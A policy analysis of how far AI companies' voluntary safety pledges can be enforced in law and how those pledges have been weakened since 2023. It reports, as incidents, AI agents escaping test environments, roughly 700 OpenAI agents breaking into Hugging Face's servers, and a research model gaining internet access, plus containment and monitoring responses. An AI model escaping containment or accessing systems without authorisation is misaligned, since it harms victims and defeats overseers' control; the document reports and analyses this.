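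Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, promised on its website not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting that information to marketers, including the age ranges of customers' children. It then rewrote the policy to allow this and kept renting information collected under the old one. The FTC alleged that breaking the original promise was deceptive and that applying the new policy to old information was unfair. Gateway settled in 2004, agreeing to get customers' consent before applying such a change to information it already held and to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

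The unfairness charge is the relevant one for AI companies, which also reserve the right to rewrite their policies. Gateway's customers had already given it their information under the old terms, and a new policy could not undo that. The charge would be harder to support for an AI company's subscribers, since they can usually cancel the next month if they dislike the change. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may never have been customers.

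In *A view from DC*, an opinion column for privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce the Joint Commitment if companies break it. President Trump did not mention this possibility, and Duball noted that his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The FTC has nevertheless opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which reportedly covers their controls on AI agents and incidents in which agents got out of test environments.

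Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the FTC act against a company that deceives customers about a commitment, which falls short of enforcing the commitment itself. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had never hired one, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case. The case would be much weaker if the company admitted that it had changed its mind about hiring an auditor.

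### Puffery, from pasta to oil

A company that misses its own standards may still escape liability if its claims were too vague to test. Lawyers call such claims puffery. In 2004, for example, a federal appeals court held that a pasta maker could advertise "America's Favorite Pasta" because no reasonable buyer would take the slogan as a specific, measurable fact.

The FTC recently argued for a broad version of this defence. The District of Columbia sued Exxon Mobil, BP, Chevron and Shell in 2020, accusing them of misleading consumers about climate change, and a judge let the case continue (Mondaq, *DC court allows DC Attorney General's greenwashing lawsuit against fossil fuel companies*). In December 2026 the FTC sided with the oil companies, accusing the District of trying to "twist" deception law (Newsroom America, *FTC Backs Oil and Gas Defendants in D.C. Climate Deception Case*, 2026).

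The FTC's *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* classes the companies' advertisements about corporate reputation, sustainability and brand identity as puffery. It makes three further arguments that would matter to AI companies:

- A court should judge the statements a consumer saw together, and should not add up years of corporate messaging.
- Silence is not deceptive unless it makes something the company said or implied misleading.
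- A claim is not material merely because consumers "might" have behaved differently without it.

On this reasoning, a company could say that it takes safety seriously without risking liability, and could probably also call its internal controls "robust", the word used in the Joint Commitment. Anthropic's schedule for publishing risk reports would not be puffery, because anyone can check the dates. Whether the promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks is puffery would depend on how precisely the company has defined "intolerable". The doctrine therefore gives companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague, as most already do.

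The other arguments would protect AI companies even more. Under them, a prosecutor could not easily combine a framework, a signing ceremony and three years of interviews to show that a company presented itself as careful. A company that skipped a test and said nothing might have committed only what the brief calls a "pure omission". Even a specific false claim about testing might not be material, since someone who subscribes to a chatbot for help with spreadsheets may never have heard of the company's safety framework.

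The point about slogans seems right. The argument against adding statements together is less convincing, because people do form an impression of a company over years, which is why companies spend money on reputation.

The brief doesn't bind the judge, but the District's consumer statute requires courts to give "due consideration and weight" to the FTC's interpretation of deception. As in *Grimaldi* in Europe, the judge has a legal duty to consider a non-binding text. Law360's *Energy Companies' Win In NYC Greenwashing Suit Affirmed* reports that a New York appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against the oil companies, and the FTC cites that October ruling.

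The FTC may be less forgiving of AI companies. In 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI systems with "undisclosed ideological objectives". According to *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026), by the Washington Legal Foundation, a critic that may be describing the proposal at its worst, the agency could pursue a company that called its model superior at answering questions if it found the answers poorly supported. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, objected in comments on the FTC's approach to AI accuracy that the agency does not police claims nobody can objectively verify. If a claim to be "superior" can be deceptive, a claim to be "responsible" is probably not always puffery.

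### Suits under state law

State courts can be more receptive to lawsuits over statements a company makes to defend its reputation. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions at its Asian suppliers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Nike could be liable under consumer law if its factual statements were false, even though they did not describe its shoes. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million.

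Kasky did not claim to have lost anything himself. In 2004, California's voters barred such suits by requiring private claimants to have lost money or property. The state's Attorney General can still sue without such a loss, which is one reason he brought the most important case about an AI company's safety assurances, rather than a private claimant.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its November complaint that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The office also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the state's accusation of "misleading statements to consumers and the public". OpenAI could plausibly call a phrase like "appropriate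 safeguards" puffery, but "constant oversight" is riskier because a court can check it against the monitoring logs.

Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive practices act. The Attorney General cites the company's public statements, and according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. Whether "safe" is a factual claim may depend on the context in which OpenAI used the word.

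### The private suit over Hugging Face

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House signing, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the same attack. Fuller accounts of the complaint support neither Duball's claim that the suit is a class action nor the connection Duball draws with SB 53.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST is suing under the unfair competition law, which lets claimants rely on a breach of another law. Here that law is California's computer crime statute, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. The complaint also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That section and SB 53 both took effect in January 2026, which may explain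 why the two have been confused. A private claim under SB 53 itself would be difficult because only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties.

LASST still has to show that it lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. This argument is plausible because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer after the association diverted staff time in a similar way.

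The word "knowingly" may be a bigger problem. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents because the main federal statute requires intentional access. Section 1714.46 removes a defence but doesn't prove what OpenAI knew. LASST's best evidence may be the dates in the complaint, which says that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, and that the agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 10 July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, adds the allegation that about 700 agents took part, in tests that OpenAI ran without its usual filters against dangerous hacking.

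LASST is asking for an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no court appears to have ruled on it by early December.

The case does not depend on any promise, but the order would impose much the same duty as a clause in the Joint Commitment, which OpenAI's representative signed that day. That clause is about keeping models from breaking into computer systems. OpenAI could not amend the order the way it can amend a policy.

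### Why the public usually has no contract

A promise to the public can be a contract. In 1891 the makers of the Carbolic Smoke Ball, a device that people sniffed to prevent influenza, advertised that they would pay £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still caught the disease. They said they had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show their sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought one, used it three times a day for weeks and fell ill. The English Court of Appeal held in 1892 that she had accepted the company's offer by doing what the advertisement asked.

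In a safety framework, a company doesn't ask the public to do anything, so there is no offer for anyone to accept. Customers might reply that they paid for a product whose maker had published the promise, but a similar argument failed against Northwest Airlines, which had given passengers' records to NASA for research despite a privacy statement on its website. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' claims in 2004. The judge held that the statement was not a contract and observed that the passengers did not say they had read it.

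American courts can sometimes enforce a promise made without a bargain, under the doctrine of promissory estoppel. The claimant must have relied on the promise in a way the promisor should have expected. In England the doctrine is generally only a defence, so it would not let anyone sue a company for abandoning a pledge.

Managers at U.S. Steel told steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, that their mills would stay open as long as they were profitable, and the workers tried to raise output. When the company announced that it would close the mills, the workers sued. They had a much stronger case than the average chatbot user would have over a broken AI safety promise. A federal appeals court still ruled against them in 1980, largely because it accepted the company's way of calculating profit, which showed that the mills were not profitable. An AI company that promises to hold back a model with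 "unacceptable" risks, and assesses those risks itself, would have a similar advantage in court.

The most likely claimant may be another company that signed the same pledge. Suppose one developer delays a model for three months because a competitor promised to do the same, and the competitor then releases its own. The first developer has relied on the promise and can estimate what it lost. But the competitor would point to the word "voluntary" in the Seoul text, and a court might not think it reasonable to give up three months' revenue because of a voluntary pledge. Two competitors that agreed to withhold products could also face antitrust claims.

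### Musk and OpenAI's founding mission

Most public pledges lack a promisee, but OpenAI's seemed to have one in Elon Musk. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and Musk gave it tens of millions of dollars. He sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had broken a "founding agreement" by turning it into a commercial business. OpenAI denied that the agreement existed. Musk dropped that suit and brought a new one in federal court. One of his claims there was that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money only for the original purpose.

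In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before trial because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. But in January 2026 she sent the case to a jury. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Musk lost the $150 billion case in May.

The verdict shows how difficult it is to hold a company to its founding mission in court, even for a donor who had private emails with the founders. Someone who had only read the mission statement on OpenAI's website would have had far less evidence. The verdict does not establish that a founding mission can never bind a company, because juries do not give reasons and OpenAI had also argued that Musk sued too late. That defence could defeat his claims whatever anyone had promised.

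State attorneys general had more success because they supervise charities. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware declined to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted conditions. One requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. OpenAI therefore owes this commitment to officials who can sue if the company breaks it.

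### Safety statements in a prospectus

Investors are the other group whose reliance on a company's statements courts may recognise. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its first public share offering in 2026. Duball, citing Reuters, says the prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of the harm that errors, misalignment or security failures could cause as models act more autonomously.

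A company that describes its safety policy in such a document takes on a new legal risk. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the registered shares can sue the company over a material false statement without proving that it meant to deceive them or, usually, that they read the statement. A federal statute protects many predictions by listed companies if they come with adequate warnings. The statute excludes initial public offerings, but judges have developed a similar rule.

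Courts have been reluctant to treat statements of principle as factual claims. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted the company's code of conduct and resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken it. The share price fell and shareholders sued. A federal appeals court held in 2017 that the code was aspirational and did not imply that everyone at the company obeyed it.

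An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in 2010. Investors sued, claiming that the company had boasted about its safety record and published a misleadingly low accident rate. A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

A prospectus that says Anthropic aims to develop AI responsibly would resemble Hewlett-Packard's code. If it falsely said that an outsider had reviewed every risk report, the case would look more like Massey's. Warning investors about a risk may not protect a company that already knows the problem has occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned that security problems could harm its business. The investors alleged that Alphabet already knew of a serious one. Anthropic had publicly disclosed its models' break-ins before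 the prospectus became public, which should make a similar complaint harder.

Securities law also protects investors rather than the people AI safety commitments are meant to protect. Shareholders can recover what they lost when the share price fell, but someone hurt by a company's model cannot sue under securities law for that harm. If a company broke its policy and the share price rose, investors would have no loss to recover.

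### Misleading people about a promise, and breaking it

A company might announce in January that it will release no model until outside testers have finished with it, then release one in July before they finish. Its liability for deception would depend on what it believed and said between the announcement and the release.

If the company never meant to wait, its January announcement was a lie. English judges held in 1885 that a false statement of intention is a misstatement of fact, in a case about directors who said they were borrowing money for one purpose but intended to use it for another. Lord Justice Bowen remarked that the state of a man's mind "is as much a fact as the state of his digestion". If the company meant what it said in January but was still telling customers in July that testers had cleared every model, it misled them in July.

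Suppose the company was sincere in January, announced in June that it could no longer wait, and released the model in July. It has broken its promise, and people may reasonably think it acted wrongly. But it has not deceived anybody, so neither the FTC nor a shareholder would have much of a case. Only someone who had a contract, or had relied on the promise in the way estoppel requires, could bring a claim over the broken promise itself.

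A deception case can still lead to a lasting duty. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and accepted a twenty-year order that required regular outside audits. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The order created new obligations and did not turn the original promises into law. Facebook could rewrite its privacy policy whenever it liked, but it could not change the order just by telling users; it needed the FTC's agreement or a legal ruling.

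## How the AI commitments have fared since 2023

Unlike Facebook, which needed the FTC's agreement to change its order, AI companies can change most of their safety commitments without anyone's permission. Their behaviour since 2023 is therefore a fair test of how long such promises last without outside constraint. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only about three years and a dozen or so companies, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Keeping a promise has also rarely been clearly against a company's interests, so individual episodes are more informative than averages.

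### The texts are still in force

No company seems to have publicly withdrawn from the 2023 White House commitments or the Seoul pledge. The White House commitments have even outlasted a piece of law, the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody undid the commitments. This is only weak evidence that the commitments are strong, since a new president has little reason to cancel promises that place no obligations on the government.

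The companies said the 2023 commitments would last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now cover some of those issues, so a company could argue that its promises have expired, though none appears to have done so.

A company's commitments can also outlast its work on frontier models. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, one of the first seven signatories, in March 2024. Inflection joined the Seoul pledge two months later and is still on the White House list, but it no longer competes to build the most capable models.

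### What the White House signatories did

Wang and colleagues assessed whether the companies had kept the eight White House commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models and whether it offered rewards for reporting flaws. They answered every question for all sixteen companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

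The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple, the last company to sign, scored 13.

Companies did well where compliance required little of them. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps to market the models. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, but eight companies passed automatically because they did not make models that generate either. The other eight averaged 84 per cent.

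Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 per cent, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies scored at most two points out of three, and the average would be below 21 per cent even if all five had scored two.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it, so a company that scored zero may have kept the commitment without disclosing how. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child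 sexual exploitation.

It is harder still to tell whether the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish their documents, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. A company that promises what it already does will score highly for compliance without its promise being tested.

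### The Seoul deadline

Each company that signed the Seoul pledge promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The pledge is a clearer test because most signatories did not yet have such a framework.

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published frameworks by the Paris summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written theirs before Seoul. Several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the last two weeks before the deadline, which suggests that they acted because of it. A few companies that joined the pledge later, such as Magic, also produced frameworks.

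xAI's document was only a draft. It applied to future models, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the finished framework in August.

The other six signatories were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai. None of them appears to have published a comparable framework by the deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none sixteen months later, in June 2026. Both received bad grades in the index, but neither has faced any other obvious penalty.

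The pledge led perhaps six or seven companies to write a policy they might otherwise have put off, and others ignored it. Publishing a document is also about the easiest thing the pledge required.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed before 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. It also promised to pause if a model was about to need safeguards that were not ready.

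Anthropic's promise always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would also have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

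If a commitment counts as weakened whenever a new version permits conduct that the old one ruled out, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause well before dropping it. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to pause if its safeguards were late, even if an ordinary, somewhat careless competitor was a month away from a dangerous model. From October 2024, it could have gone ahead in that situation.

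The changelog in Anthropic's current policy records some smaller changes of the same kind:

- In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter one had forced teams to test often instead of testing well.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below.
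- On 14 May 2025 it decided that its level 3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders.

About a week after the last change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied level 3. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers that concerned it were more likely to come from many users bypassing the safeguards. That may well be correct, but Anthropic had narrowed a requirement just before having to meet it, and didn't need agreement from anyone outside the company.

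### February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and removed the pledge. Its main argument for the change, made in both *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and its current policy, is that a developer that pauses alone lets the least careful companies set the pace.

Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen", but it had already decided not to keep its promise alone if doing so meant falling behind its competitors.

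Anthropic gave further reasons in a post published the same day. It said its thresholds were much blurrier than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it hoped, and that one company might be unable to meet some of the higher requirements. RAND had described its top level of security as "currently not possible".

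Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher levels to be easy to reach. It rejected that option because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. The company deserves some credit for this, since quietly redefining the levels would have drawn far less criticism.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It promised to maintain its level 3 protections whatever its competitors did, and it added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. The old policy would have required security against state-backed thieves for more capable models, but Anthropic turned this requirement into a recommendation to the industry. It also removed an earlier warning point, which a model would have reached when it could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable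 level.

The commitment to delay remained only in the clauses that depend on competitors. In April Anthropic added that it might also consider pausing in other cases, which committed it to very little.

### Was it a breach?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but viewed it more favorably after reading it closely. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception to avoid pausing, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow.

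They also saw losses. A risk report that admits to an unacceptable danger and justifies going ahead will not attract the scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, that breaking the old pledge would have. Other companies might copy the retreat without copying the new reports. Anthropic could also have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for safety work or a board vote before it released its most capable models.

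The argument from honesty assumes that Anthropic would not have paused anyway, which Williams and Freund say they already believed. If they are right, the pledge would have failed the hardest test of durability, and removing it only revealed the failure early. But a public promise also makes a company more likely to do what it promised, because breaking it would be embarrassing. For someone who thought there was a one in four chance that Anthropic would pause, the change is a loss, even if the new policy is more candid.

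The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon" in making important decisions. He can make that complaint without showing a legal breach.

Anthropic can reasonably argue that it kept to the policy's wording. The policy allowed for amendment, its exception already covered careless competitors, and Anthropic amended it without having released a model that the old version prohibited. But Williams and Freund, who are fairly sympathetic to the company, write that it gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it. Under Scanlon's account of promising, it is wrong to create such an expectation carelessly, even if no one later breaks the exact words. The charge that Anthropic misled people therefore looks stronger than the charge that it broke the policy.

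### The other companies' pledges to pause

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention, but three of its competitors had also made their promises to stop less firm.

| Company | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if safeguards are not ready | February 2026: promises to delay only in cases that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models with medium risk or less after safeguards | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
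| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put a model on hold, or take extra precautions, if it nears a threshold before protections are ready | February 2025: adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model whose risk is critical | By June 2026: weakened, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers |

The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the review that the July 2026 news stories reported. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. No company got more than a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat in particular for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

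Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their promises depend on competitors about a year before the February 2026 change, so the dates don't support blaming that change for the other companies' retreat. Anthropic may still have set the example, because it widened its own exception for careless competitors in October 2024, before either of them. The reviewers are more persuasive in their broader complaint that when every developer excuses itself from strict rules its competitors don't follow, each company's exception gives the others a reason to use theirs.

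The review calls for some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several panel members share its worries. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights. The institute acknowledges that it could not check the companies' statements and had to assume their official reports were truthful. These concerns do not affect the main finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

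According to New England Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the companies had "quietly backed away" from some protocols. The word "quietly" is unfair to Anthropic, which explained its decision in a long public post.

The frameworks have weakened in some respects but not all. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misaligned models and internal use to the risks its framework covers. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but a year later it listed harmful manipulation among the four dangers in the separate framework it wrote for regulators. European rules name the same danger, so OpenAI probably restored it because it had to. The reviewers noticed that companies were publishing fuller documents as legal deadlines approached, but that many of these documents still lacked measurable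 thresholds and a clear statement of who could stop a release.

Companies have also changed promises they made outside the frameworks. The institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

### When keeping a promise costs something

Anthropic's level 3 safeguards are the best early example of a company giving up something substantial because of a safety commitment. To meet its own standard for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic credits its safety policy with making teams treat such work as a condition of launching a model.

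This is Anthropic's own account, and the company may have built something similar without the policy. It also says the safeguards placed a reasonable burden on its operations. The episode shows that a voluntary policy can direct engineers' time, but not what Anthropic would have done if the classifiers had been six months late.

OpenAI has twice paused some of its model development. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios reported the pause in a story about OpenAI's plans to rewrite its safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November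 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The Preparedness Framework does not seem to have required either pause. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to halt development if a model reached the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability before the company had worked out adequate safeguards. For the "High" level below that, it mainly required safeguards before release. OpenAI said it stopped in September because of a containment failure, which is different from a model crossing a capability threshold. An unpublished rule may have applied, but on the published text, OpenAI went further than it had promised.

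Eleven days without frontier training sets back a company in a close race. But OpenAI also had strong reasons to accept the delay: its agents had already attacked another company, California was investigating, and a second escape could have been disastrous for the business as well as the victims. A pause to repair a leak is also much easier to accept than an open-ended one, because managers can see how it will end. Holding back a finished model for months while a competitor sells a similar one would be a harder test, and no company is known to have faced it because of a published commitment.

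By mid-2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all spoken in favour of being able to slow or pause development. The Future of Life Institute observes that each attached heavy conditions. Several companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop together on terms that outsiders could verify. None of the leaders offered to stop first.

### Anthropic reaches its acceleration threshold

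In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the most serious threshold in its policy, the one for AI that automates AI research. It based this on the part of the threshold about a doubled pace of AI progress, not the part about models that could replace its research staff.

To meet that part, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial share of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. A doubled rate means two years' progress in one. If bigger computers and better methods together normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times more effective, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

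The announcement came after several months of shifting assessments. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares the successive documents, including Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering.

| Date in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that leading indicators point to an acceleration of less than a factor of two |
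| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and adds that it has missed an acceleration before |
| 5 November | METR publishes its view that Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold by July |
| 9 November | Anthropic does not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
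| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

METR, which had seen the unredacted August report, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, just below the threshold of two. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. A threshold that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2 is a poor trigger for a major decision, because an honest measurement error could easily put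 a company on either side of it.

The November decision is even harder to check. It depends on forecasts, and Anthropic kept some of them confidential, saying they could help other developers go faster. The filing does not identify the future models it refers to or give a date for them.

### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Anthropic's policy attaches five plans to it:

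1. complete ambitious research projects on security;
2. keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for threats from staff or from AI systems;
3. assess systematically how its models behave, partly by examining their internal workings;
4. become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
5. report on all of this, with at least one independent outside reviewer.

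Anthropic could have a duty to delay only under the clauses about competitors, which apply if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are all demonstrably careful. A clear lead seems unlikely with OpenAI so close behind, and it would be difficult to know enough about every rival's precautions to be sure they were adequate.

Anthropic had finished one of the five plans before the announcement. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for attacking its own safeguards. Anthropic compared the system's results with those of outsiders who had tested its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. The work was demanding, though Anthropic set the goal and judged the result.

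The company otherwise told investors that it was still assessing the data and what the threshold implied, and that more reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. The company may have told investors first because they can sue over a misleading prospectus. As of early December, it does not appear to have delayed training or release.

Anthropic's chief executive has argued for more restraint across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company and would not slow frontier development on its own.

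Under its old pledge, Anthropic would have been in a much more awkward position in November 2026. Its policy of May 2025 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company understood in nearly the same way, as two years of progress in one. Reaching that threshold would have required, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to either pause or invoke its exception and explain publicly which competitor had compelled it to do so. It dropped the pledge less than nine months before it would have faced that choice.

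It might also have been slower to announce that it had reached the threshold. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's reasons for the change was that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has reached a threshold if doing so would force it to stop.

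## How long treaty rules last and how they are enforced

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause as soon as it published a new policy. A state that wants to leave a treaty usually has to give notice and wait, and it can't rewrite the treaty on its own. But under most treaties, nobody can force a state to comply when complying would harm its interests.

### How a state can leave a treaty

The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 26 requires the parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith. Under article 54, a state may leave in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Under article 55, the treaty normally continues for the remaining states even if they are now too few to have brought it into force.

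Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that has this right must give at least twelve months' notice. In August 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed. North Korea formally remained a party and submitted a report on its human rights record in 2000.

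Another party's breach can also release a state, but only if the breach is serious. Article 60 covers repudiation of the treaty and violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may end or suspend it. If it has more than two, the others can end it for the offender only if they all agree, though a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

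Changed circumstances are an even narrower ground for ending a treaty. Under article 62, the change must be one the parties did not foresee, and it must have removed an essential basis of their consent and radically transformed what they still have to do. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and tried to end the treaty in 1992, partly because communism had fallen and people knew more about the environmental damage. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that these changes were not enough and that the treaty was still in force, but Hungary has never built its main dam, at Nagymaros.

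Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge, which included careless competitors and slow governments, would probably also have failed under article 62. Anthropic's policy already had an exception for careless competitors, so the company could hardly have claimed that they were unforeseen.

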